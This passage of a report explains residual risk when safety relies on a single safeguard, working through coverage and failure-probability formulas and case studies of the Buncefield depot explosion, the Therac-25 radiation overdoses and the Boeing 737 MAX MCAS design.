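# Residual risk when AI safety depends on a single safeguard

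## What residual risk is and how one safeguard changes it

Residual risk is the risk that remains when safeguards are in place, including the chance that those safeguards fail. Engineers in the chemical, nuclear and aviation industries have worked with the idea for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same problem. A company may release a powerful system because a filter blocks dangerous requests, or let it work unattended because a monitor watches its actions. Someone then has to judge how much risk is left. This is hardest when safety depends mostly on one safeguard, because a mistake about how well it works affects nearly the whole risk estimate.

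Inherent risk is the risk with no safeguard in place. A fuel tank has a high inherent risk of overflowing if its level gauge sometimes sticks and nothing else can stop the pump. An automatic cut-off switch lowers that risk, and what remains is the residual risk. Both risks are estimates. The people responsible, or a regulator on the public's behalf, decide what risk is acceptable, meaning the level at which they agree to stop adding safeguards.

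Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives figures for that decision at fuel depots. A matrix in its *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) rates accidents by their yearly likelihood and the number of people they would kill. An accident that would kill one person is "broadly acceptable" if it is likely less than once in 100,000 years. The limit is once in a million years for two to ten deaths, and once in ten million years for 11 to 50. Between those limits and once in 10,000 years, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as is reasonably practicable, which in British practice means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. There is less agreement about the risk from a site as a whole. HSE cites an upper limit that makes an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable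 if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years, but Britain has no agreed national figure for when such a risk becomes broadly acceptable.

A safeguard can prevent a harmful event, detect it in time for somebody to act, or limit the damage afterwards. At a fuel depot, a cut-off valve prevents an overflow, a level alarm detects an approaching one, and a bund (a wall around the tank) holds the spilled fuel. In AI, a limit on computing power is meant to prevent developers from building a dangerous system at all, a monitor detects misbehaviour, and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) limits how far a misbehaving system can reach. Detection helps only if somebody responds. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator in a well designed system fails to act when needed. An alarm that relies on a person therefore fails about one time in ten, even if its sensor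 works perfectly.

### A simple model with coverage

A short formula brings these quantities together:

annual residual risk = demand rate × [(1 − c) + c × p] × severity

A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard must work to prevent harm. The demand rate is the number of demands per year, including those that never reach the safeguard. Coverage, c, is the share of dangerous routes that pass through the safeguard. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the safeguard fails when a demand reaches it. Severity is the harm done each time, in deaths, pounds or another suitable unit. The bracket adds the terms for harm that bypasses the safeguard, 1 − c, and harm that gets through it, c × p.

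The formula is a simplification that this report uses to compare different kinds of cases on the same scale; no standard prescribes it. It assumes that p is the same on every occasion, that severity is the same on every route, and that the demand rate is fixed. In practice, people may well take more risks because they trust a safeguard, which would raise the demand rate.

Suppose that a safeguard covers 90 per cent of the dangerous routes and fails on one demand in a hundred. The fraction of the inherent risk that remains is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.109, or about 11 per cent. Making the safeguard ten times more reliable lowers this only to about 10.1 per cent, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the uncovered routes, which greater reliability does not affect.

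| Coverage (c) | Failure probability (p) | Share of inherent risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Widening coverage from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces residual risk far more than a tenfold gain in reliability does. Yet p is easier to measure, because a tester can run a thousand trials on a safeguard and count the failures, whereas measuring coverage, c, requires knowing about routes that perhaps nobody has listed. A developer who reports that a filter stops 99 per cent of the dangerous requests it receives has reported p but not c. If the danger comes from people trying to get around the safeguard, c is also unlikely to stay constant, because they will look for uncovered routes.

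### Layers of protection analysis

Process engineers estimate residual risk with a method called layers of protection analysis (LOPA), in which a "layer" is a safeguard. The chemical industry developed LOPA in the 1990s to be less laborious than a full probabilistic model of a plant and more exact than a panel's judgment that a risk is high or low. British fuel depots adopted it after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a task group of companies and regulators wanted a more consistent way to decide how reliable a tank's overfill protection has to be.

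The analyst starts with one harmful outcome, such as an explosion after a petrol tank overflows, and estimates how many people it could kill. The analyst then lists the initiating events, which are all the events that could lead to an overflow if nothing intervened, such as a stuck gauge, a valve left open, or a delivery sent to the wrong tank. For each event, the analyst estimates how often it happens per year, lists the safeguards that could prevent it from causing the harm, and assigns each safeguard a probability of failure. The analyst multiplies the event's frequency by all of these probabilities, and by the probabilities of relevant circumstances that are not safeguards, such as still weather or a spark.

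The analyst then sums the frequencies for all the initiating events and compares the total with the target for an accident of that size. If ten initiating events each just meet the target on their own, the tank as a whole exceeds it by a factor of ten. When the total is too high, the engineer can use the size of the gap to decide what to build. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes how to convert the missing risk reduction into a failure probability that an automatic safety system can then meet.

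Engineers grade such systems by safety integrity level (SIL). For a system that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.01, and SIL 2 means one between 0.01 and 0.001. The scale continues in the same way to SIL 4, the most dependable level, which ends at 0.00001. HSE's 2009 benchmark for large petrol tanks is fully automatic overfill protection to SIL 1.

The multiplication holds only if the safeguards are independent of the initiating event and of one another. If the initiating event is a stuck gauge, an alarm that reads from the same gauge gets no credit. HSE therefore wants ordinary control equipment kept separate from the safety system wherever a fault in that equipment would place more demands on the safety system. LOPA has no separate term for coverage, so it can account for coverage only through the list of initiating events. A route that bypasses a safeguard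 should be listed with no credit for that safeguard, but the list will omit any route that nobody thought of.

In an invented example, a fuel tank's gauge fails during a delivery 0.5 times a year, or once every two years. A separate switch should close the inlet valve when the fuel rises too high, but it fails on one demand in a hundred (p = 0.01). The tank then overflows 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once every 200 years. If somebody disables the switch, p becomes 1 and the tank overflows once every two years.

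Suppose that one overflow in 200 happens in still air and meets a spark, and that the explosion would kill between two and ten people. With the switch working, there would be 0.000025 fatal explosions a year, or one in 40,000 years. On HSE's matrix, this is tolerable only if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable. To reach the broadly acceptable line of one in a million years, the operator would have to cut the frequency by a factor of 25. That takes another independent safeguard with a failure probability of 0.04 or less, which a SIL 1 system can provide. With the switch disabled, there would be one fatal explosion in 400 years, which is 25 times the highest frequency the matrix covers.

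### The Buncefield explosion

Buncefield, near Hemel Hempstead in Hertfordshire, was the fifth largest fuel distribution depot in the United Kingdom. The Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate such sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) rules, investigated for over four years and published the causes in 2011, after the criminal trials. The following account comes from their report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*.

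On the evening of Saturday 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. A gauge showed the tank's level on a screen in the control room, and an independent high-level switch, set above the gauge's alarms, should have shut the incoming pipelines automatically. At 3.05 on Sunday morning the gauge stuck, and the screen showed a steady level while the tank went on filling. The supervisors usually relied on the gauge's three alarms, but all three depended on its reading, so none sounded. Then the switch failed too. At 5.37 petrol began to spill from the vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. Just after six o'clock, when more than 250,000 litres had escaped, somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and the pump probably ignited the vapour.

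The gauge had stuck 14 times between 31 August, when the tank came back from maintenance, and the day of the explosion. That is about 50 times a year, a hundred times the figure in the invented example. At that rate, even a working switch with a p of 0.01 would let the tank overflow once every two years, if each gauge failure ended in a demand on the switch. Many did not, because supervisors sometimes noticed the fault and freed the gauge by raising it to the top and letting it settle. But this did not fix the cause of the sticking, and nobody entered any of the 14 failures in the electronic defects log. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. An analyst carrying out a LOPA at the site would have found no reliable figure for the first entry, the gauge's failure rate.

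Contractors had fitted the switch new in July 2004. It had a lever for testing. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm, and after the test the lever was supposed to go back to horizontal and be padlocked there. The lever also had a lower position, for when the same model was used as a low-level switch. On a tank that needed only high-level protection, the lower position had no use and disabled the switch. The manufacturer did not explain this. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. After each periodic test, the lever either stayed in the lower position or was free to drop into it, so a test meant to confirm that the switch worked could leave it disabled.

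Tank 912's second safeguard therefore existed only on paper. The depot had had this problem before. The previous switch on the same tank was known to be out of order by early April 2004, and the tank stayed in use for three months without it. A busy neighbouring tank ran without such a switch for at least nine months. The failure probability p should include time out of service. Nine months out of service in ten years raises p to at least 0.075, however good the device is.

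The same reasoning applies to doubt about whether the safeguard is working. The switch on the invented tank fails once in a hundred demands. If there is also a one-in-twenty chance that somebody has left it disabled without anyone knowing, the effective failure probability is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 0.06, and an overflow is expected about once in 34 years instead of once in 200. More than four-fifths of the residual risk comes from the possibility that the switch is disabled, so checking the lever's position would reduce the risk far more than a better switch would. After the accident, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

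The site also tolerated faults in each device because it had the other. The COMAH Competent Authority observed that the gauge's failings made the site more dependent on the switch, while the switch's frequent outages made it more dependent on the gauge, and that management never looked at the two together. One supervisor foresaw the problem and asked for a back-up switch. A third safeguard, a red emergency stop button on the control-room screen, was supposed to close the valves on the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that.

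The explosion injured more than 40 people. By chance it killed nobody, because it happened at six on a Sunday morning, when the neighbouring industrial estate, where about 16,500 people worked, was almost empty. The fire involved over 20 tanks and burned for five days. According to the High Court's 2009 judgment in *Colour Quest Ltd & Ors v Total Downstream UK Plc & Ors*, the incident destroyed the premises of 20 businesses and left those of another 60 badly damaged and unusable, and the claims were said to exceed £750 million. The Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025) puts the cost at over £1 billion, the highest of any industrial accident in the country.

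Severity, the last term of the formula, had also been badly underestimated. HSE acknowledges that before 2005 an assessor would probably have expected such an overflow to cause a flash fire or a burning pool, with perhaps one death on the site. The safeguards for limiting damage worked little better than those for preventing it. The worst bunds lacked the strips that keep concrete joints watertight, and their sealant could not withstand fire. They leaked fuel and firefighting foam, some of which reached the groundwater. Staff had seen leaks at the joints before the accident, but the operator stated in its safety report that the site complied with industry codes.

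### Independence, common causes and defence in depth

Two safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. An assessor may multiply their failure probabilities only if they are independent. The three alarms on Tank 912 were not, because they all read the same gauge, and when it stuck, none of them sounded. If each alarm had a failure probability of 0.1 (an invented figure), nearly all of it due to the gauge, the chance of losing all three would be close to 0.1. Multiplying the three probabilities would give 0.001, which is too low by a factor of about a hundred. Companies continued to make mistakes of this sort after the accident. According to UKOPA (2025), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, the regulator examined a sample of the reliability assessments that companies had completed since Buncefield and found fundamental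 errors in how they had calculated and assigned independent safeguards.

A common-cause failure is one event or shared weakness that disables several safeguards at once, even when no wire or sensor connects them. Two identical switches, each with a failure probability of 0.01, would both fail on one demand in 10,000 if they were independent. If one failure in ten instead came from a cause that hits both, such as a wrong instruction to the fitter who services them, the shared cause would contribute 0.001 and independent failures 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00008. The total, roughly 0.0011, is eleven times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. That shared contribution is hard to measure by testing because tests usually examine one device at a time. The supervisor at Buncefield asked for a back-up switch, but if the same contractor had fitted a second one of the same model,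 it would very likely have gone in without a padlock too, leaving it open to the same failure.

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of how accidents get past several safeguards. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese whose holes open, close and move over time, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. The model helps explain why a plant can run for years with faulty safeguards and come to no harm. It is less helpful for understanding dependence between safeguards, because it can lead readers to imagine that each slice got its holes separately. At Buncefield, the gauge, the switch and the bunds were very different kinds of equipment, but the investigators traced the neglect of all of them to weaknesses in management.

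Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Three independent safeguards with a failure probability of 0.1 each let through one demand in a thousand, and so does a single safeguard with a failure probability of 0.001. Defence in depth has the advantage when a safeguard stops working and nobody notices. If one of the three stops working, the other two still block 99 demands in 100, and the risk is ten times the assessed level. If the single safeguard stops working, every demand gets through, and the risk is a thousand times the assessed level. This is one reason why some safety rules limit how much risk reduction can be credited to any one safeguard.

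## Therac-25: software replaces the hardware interlocks

At Buncefield, somebody had left the tank's second safeguard disabled. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, lacked several of the hardware safeguards that earlier machines had, because its manufacturer relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. No official body fully investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the events from lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence, and most of what follows comes from their account. They learned little about how the manufacturer had developed the software, except that one person wrote it over several years.

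### The turntable and its interlocks

The Therac-25 produced a narrow, intense beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, it treated the patient with the electrons directly, using magnets to spread the beam until it was weak enough to be safe. For deeper tumours, it fired the beam at a target to produce X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times higher than electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. Its third position held a mirror and a light for lining up the patient, and the beam was supposed to stay off.

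The main hazard was a mismatch between the beam and the turntable's position. If the machine produced the X-ray beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the beam hit the patient at nearly full strength.

An interlock is a device that stops a machine from operating unless some condition holds. Makers of radiation therapy machines traditionally fitted electromechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the turntable was in the right place. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-6 and Therac-20 with the French company CGR and kept the standard interlocks on both. These were older designs with a computer added for convenience, and the hardware could work without it. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose not to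 duplicate all of this protective hardware. Software moved the turntable, checked its position and switched on the beam.

Ion chambers on the turntable measured the radiation, so the machine could still detect an overdose in principle. But the software shut off the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough for a patient to receive a fatal dose. The detector was also not independent of the fault, because the concentrated beam that injured the patient saturated the chambers, and their low reading made the console show an underdose.

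### The six overdoses

A typical radiotherapy treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses below are estimates, because the same fault caused very different doses on different machines.

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old woman was having treatment near her collarbone at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia, after surgery for breast cancer. She felt intense heat and told the technician she had been burned. The technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads. Surgeons had to remove her breast, and she lost the use of her shoulder and arm.

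At Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July, the machine stopped five seconds into the treatment of a 40-year-old woman with cervical cancer. The console showed no dose, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The machine kept stopping and the operator kept pressing the key until the fifth stop, when the machine required a full reset. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The woman died of her cancer in November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived.

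In December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. Hospital staff considered her chemotherapy as a possible cause and X-rayed her heating pad before recording the cause as unknown. She later needed surgery and skin grafts for an ulcer and dead tissue, and survived with minor disability.

The next two accidents happened at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. On 21 March 1986 a man was receiving treatment to his upper back when the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a message the centre's manuals did not explain. According to *Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's book *Safeware*, AECL had expected to use such messages only during its own development work. The console showed 6 units of radiation out of the 202 requested, and the operator pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and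 the intercom was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The man became paralysed in both legs and one arm, and died five months later.

On 11 April the same operator saw the same message while treating a man for skin cancer on his face. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning. He died three weeks later of radiation injury to the brain.

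The last known overdose was at Yakima on 17 January 1987. A man who should have received 86 rads in total received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, but he died in April from complications of the overdose. He was the third patient killed by the machine.

The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, which helps explain why operators were willing to press the key. A therapist at another clinic counted about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The Tyler operator testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

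### The two software faults

The Tyler accidents came from a fault in how the software handled corrections. The operator typed the prescription on a screen and finished at a command line at the bottom. The software then took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer the beam. It was supposed to detect any changes the operator made during that time, but a programming error made it check only during the first part.

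On both occasions the operator had typed "x" for X-rays out of habit. She moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electrons, and returned to the command line within eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, and another part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position. But the beam settings were still those for X-rays, and the software did not check that they matched the turntable position.

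Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him that he had to type quickly. The demand rate therefore depended on the operators' skill. A clinic could use the machine safely for months while its staff were learning, then become more likely to trigger the fault as they got faster.

The second fault, behind the 1987 Yakima accident, was in the check on the turntable's position. The software skipped this check whenever a certain variable was zero. A setup routine added one to the variable on every pass instead of setting it to one. The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. At Yakima, the operator gave the command to set the turntable just as this happened, while the mirror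 was still in the beam's path, and the machine fired at full energy.

Nobody established which faults caused the first three accidents. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the Yakima fault may also have caused the earlier Hamilton accident.

### How the Therac-20's hardware hid the fault

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, looked for the same fault in the Therac-20 his centre used for teaching. He had noticed that whenever a new class of students began using the machine, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then ran without trouble for months. New students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Borger found that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses, and that the cause was the same software fault as at Tyler. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam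 off, so the fault was only a nuisance on that machine.

AECL had reused routines from the Therac-20 and parts of the older Therac-6 program in the Therac-25. This software had been used for years without injury, but on machines that also had hardware interlocks, so the record was weaker evidence of the software's safety than it seemed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software sets up a dangerous beam once in 1,000 treatments and that the hardware interlocks fail to stop it once in 10,000 such cases. The old machine would then overdose one patient in ten million treatments, and hospitals would almost certainly see no accident in 100,000 treatments. If the manufacturer kept the software and removed the interlocks, the next 100,000 treatments would produce about 100 overdoses. The accident record reflects only the product of the two failure probabilities, so a reliable second safeguard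 can hide frequent failures in the first.

The blown fuses were better evidence, because each one recorded a demand that the software had placed on the hardware. The Chicago centre's fuses had been blowing ever since it acquired its machine, but people treated this as a maintenance problem until Borger investigated. Three decades later, Leveson (2017) warns in *The Therac-25* that engineers still assume software is safe if it has been used extensively elsewhere. She objects that software is safe or unsafe only within a particular system, and a new system may lack whatever made the old one safe.

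The Therac-25's own record was too short to show whether the machine was safe. The Tyler centre had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first accident. Even if a machine overdosed one patient in 500 on average, a centre would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no overdose among its first 500 patients.

### The 1983 fault tree

In March 1983, before the accidents, AECL analysed the machine's safety using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a harmful event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analyst gives each basic failure a probability and combines these to estimate the likelihood of the harmful event.

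The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any remaining ones from their analysis. They also assumed that software does not wear out, and that computers make mistakes only because of faulty components or random disturbances such as electrical noise. They were right that software does not wear out, but a programming error is present from the first day and takes effect whenever the right sequence of inputs occurs. The absence of wear does not indicate how often that will happen.

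The fault tree nevertheless contained boxes for computer failure. AECL assigned a probability of 10^-11 to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10^-9 to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number and concluded that the boxes apparently covered only hardware failures. A reader could easily mistake the numbers for estimates of how often the computer would make these errors for any reason.

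The figures appear without a unit. If they were failure probabilities on demand, the smaller would be a million times lower than the bottom of the SIL 4 range. If they were hourly rates, the larger would mean one wrong selection in more than 28,000 years of continuous running. AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, which produced six known overdoses in little more than four years, or at least one for every eight machine-years of service.

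No test could have supported numbers that small. AECL's quality assurance manager said at a meeting that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When users questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. AECL mostly tested the whole machine and did little testing of the software alone. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would not show whether dangerous failures happen once every 10,000 hours or once every billion.

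AECL used a very different figure in a later safety analysis, after the accidents. Leveson and Turner (1993) report in *Safety Analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to their article, that the company now assumed a general software failure rate of 10^-4 per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours, based on the machine's history. Leveson and Turner doubted that one rate could describe every kind of software error. Still, the new analysis dealt with dependence more carefully, because AECL gave the software no credit for stopping a dangerous sequence that a software fault had started.

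In her 2017 article, Leveson goes further and argues that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a specific software flaw, and that anyone who knew enough to do so could fix the flaw instead. Engineers often reply that they need such estimates to make decisions. She points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence and has lost no submarine in its 54 years. We cannot tell from that record alone how much of the success comes from excluding probabilities. The Therac-25 case supports at least the narrower rule that analysts should not credit a safeguard with reducing risk unless they have examined it.

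### The repair credited with a 100,000-fold improvement

After the Hamilton accident, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected one of the switches that indicated the turntable's position, and changed the design so that one faulty switch could no longer give the computer a wrong position. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. Yet in its final report to the FDA, the company admitted that it could not be sure what had caused the accident.

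A repair can remove only the risk that comes from the part it repairs. If the switches had caused half the risk of an overdose, making them perfect would have halved the total. Repairing them could have reduced the total by a factor of 100,000 only if they had caused at least 99.999 per cent of it. Leveson and Turner think that the Hamilton overdose probably came from the software, in which case the repair did little or nothing to prevent another.

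The claim also made the next accident harder to recognise. Yakima's machine received the modifications in September 1985, three months before the first overdose there. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, with such an improvement in safety, the staff "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". When they asked AECL anyway, the company sent two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although it already knew about the Hamilton accident.

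AECL had given much the same answer before. In 1985 the Kennestone physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers told him it could not. After the first Tyler accident, an AECL engineer reportedly said the machine could not overdose a patient and suggested an electrical fault in the building or equipment. An independent firm found no such fault, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. The second overdose there happened four days later. Each report was evidence that the software might be failing, but AECL interpreted the reports by assuming the software was safe, when it should have used them to test that assumption.

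### Restoring independent protection

In September 1985, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended that an independent hardware device verify the turntable's position, and Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked for one that November. AECL did not install one. The bureau also wanted certain malfunctions to force a full reset, but AECL only reduced the number of times an operator could press the proceed key, from five to three.

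AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents with a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch open, which blocked one way of triggering one fault. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers, declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a plan for correcting it. AECL and the FDA were still negotiating that plan when the second Yakima overdose exposed a different fault. In February 1987 the American and Canadian authorities had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and that advice stood until August.

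The final plan, issued in July 1987, corrected both known faults and made 23 other software changes. Any interruption related to the dose would now force the operator to enter the whole prescription again. The most important additions worked without the software:

- A hardware circuit would shut off the beam after a single pulse that was too strong, instead of waiting for three high readings.
- A position sensor on the turntable would show operators where it really was.
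- An interlock would prevent X-ray treatment unless the target and filter were in place.

During AECL's later safety analysis, an outside consultant inspected the code that controlled beam spreading and energy selection and found no path that would make it fail. But the code was too complex, and the time too short, for the inspection to give much confidence in the code's reliability. AECL therefore added more hardware protection, with computer-independent interlocks for both functions due to be installed by mid-1989.

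Ed Miller, the FDA official who had followed the case, wrote in 1987 that nobody could be certain of having found every dangerous software error, but he was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe. He no longer had to assume that the original software was free of faults, because the single-pulse circuit could stop a dangerous beam even if nobody had found the error that caused it.

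## Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and an assumed pilot response

Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognise a certain malfunction and correct it within seconds. That assumption allowed Boeing to accept a design in which a single sensor could trigger the malfunction. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Two reviews from autumn 2019 explain most of what went wrong in the safety assessment. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) is by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft in 2017.

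### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots normally use the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS instead used it to change how heavy the column felt.

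MCAS was active only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, and moved it back once the reading fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if they did and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

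The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one of them at a time. If that sensor kept wrongly showing a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down again after every correction. The crew could stop this with two cut-off switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, but they then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand.

### Severity classes and the single-failure rule

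Aviation engineers classify a malfunction by its effect on the flight, and the class determines how often it may happen. The customary limits are:

| Class | Effect | Highest allowed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | Once in 10 million flight hours |
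| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | Once in a billion flight hours |

Another rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If one broken sensor could destroy the aircraft, the designer has to add protection against it. The rule does not apply to a malfunction whose worst effect is classified as major.

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. Under that rating, MCAS could rely on a single sensor, and Boeing did not make it compare the two sensors' readings. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the Indonesian investigators of the first crash later found that this design had met all certification requirements.

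A false activation counted as hazardous if it happened outside the normal range of flight conditions. Boeing met the limit for hazardous failures, one in ten million per flight hour, by multiplying the probability of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. This allowed the failure itself to happen as often as once in 10,000 hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was intended for choosing flight tests, not for calculating risk.

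### The pilots as a safeguard inside the rating

Boeing told the NTSB in 2019 that it had chosen "major" because it expected pilots to notice the moving trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier column, and believed they could then return to level flight using the column or the trim. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cut-off switches. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing made them for all its models.

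The rating therefore described how bad the malfunction would be after the pilots had dealt with it. In the terms used earlier for fuel tanks, Boeing had estimated the residual severity and treated it as the inherent severity. The pilots' response was a safeguard, but it had no separate failure probability that anyone could check.

The size of the hidden credit follows from the severity table. Suppose that a false activation happens once in 100,000 flight hours, the most that the major class allows, and destroys the aircraft whenever the pilots fail to respond properly. Crashes would stay within the limit of one per billion flight hours only if the pilots failed at most once in 10,000 activations. An automatic safety system with that failure rate would be on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. If pilots instead failed one time in ten, HSE's typical figure for an operator in a well designed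 industrial system, there would be a crash every million flight hours, a thousand times the limit.

Airline pilots may well do better than one in ten. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study supporting even Boeing's assumed response time of four seconds, one to recognise the fault and three to react. In that time the stabiliser would move only a little over one degree, which a pilot should easily overcome.

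The figures came from FAA instructions for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and what to do about it. The three-second delay dates back to at least 1968, when crews constantly watched the autopilot. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer response times, even for events the pilots expected. In FAA studies, non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond.

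FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond correctly if, among other conditions, they showed that the warnings were designed to minimise crew errors. Boeing's own, stricter design instructions prioritised eliminating a hazard, or designing protection against it, over relying on pilots. The panel concluded that Boeing had not followed these instructions for MCAS.

### What Boeing tested

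Boeing used an engineering simulator to test how pilots responded to a false MCAS activation. The simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing wanted to evaluate the response regardless of the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor.

A real sensor fault also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on one side of the cockpit, which sets off warnings that the two sides disagree. It activates the stick shaker too, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. Pilots then face several alarms with different checklists and have to work out which to follow while the nose keeps dropping. The NTSB found that neither the simulator tests nor the safety analysis had considered the combined effect of these alarms.

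The pilots were therefore not independent of the failure they were meant to correct. The faulty sensor made their response necessary and also set off the other alarms, which made a correct response less likely. Tank 912's alarms at Buncefield had a similar weakness, because they relied on the gauge that had stuck.

Boeing also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully retrim the aircraft each time. But each activation gives the crew another chance to make a mistake. If they had a 1 per cent chance of getting each correction wrong (an invented figure), they would have about an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong in 20 activations. In practice, the chance of error would probably rise as the crew became tired or distracted, and any error would leave the aircraft in a worse position for the next activation.

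Airline pilots also knew less than the pilots in the simulator. Boeing's draft manual for flight crews had described MCAS, but the description was removed around early 2016. The FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand MCAS either.

### More authority without a full reassessment

MCAS originally worked only at high speed. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend it to low speeds, where the aircraft had behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". On both accident flights, the first MCAS command lasted nine or ten seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, that moves the stabiliser about two and a half degrees, more than twice as far as it would move if the pilots responded in the assumed four seconds.

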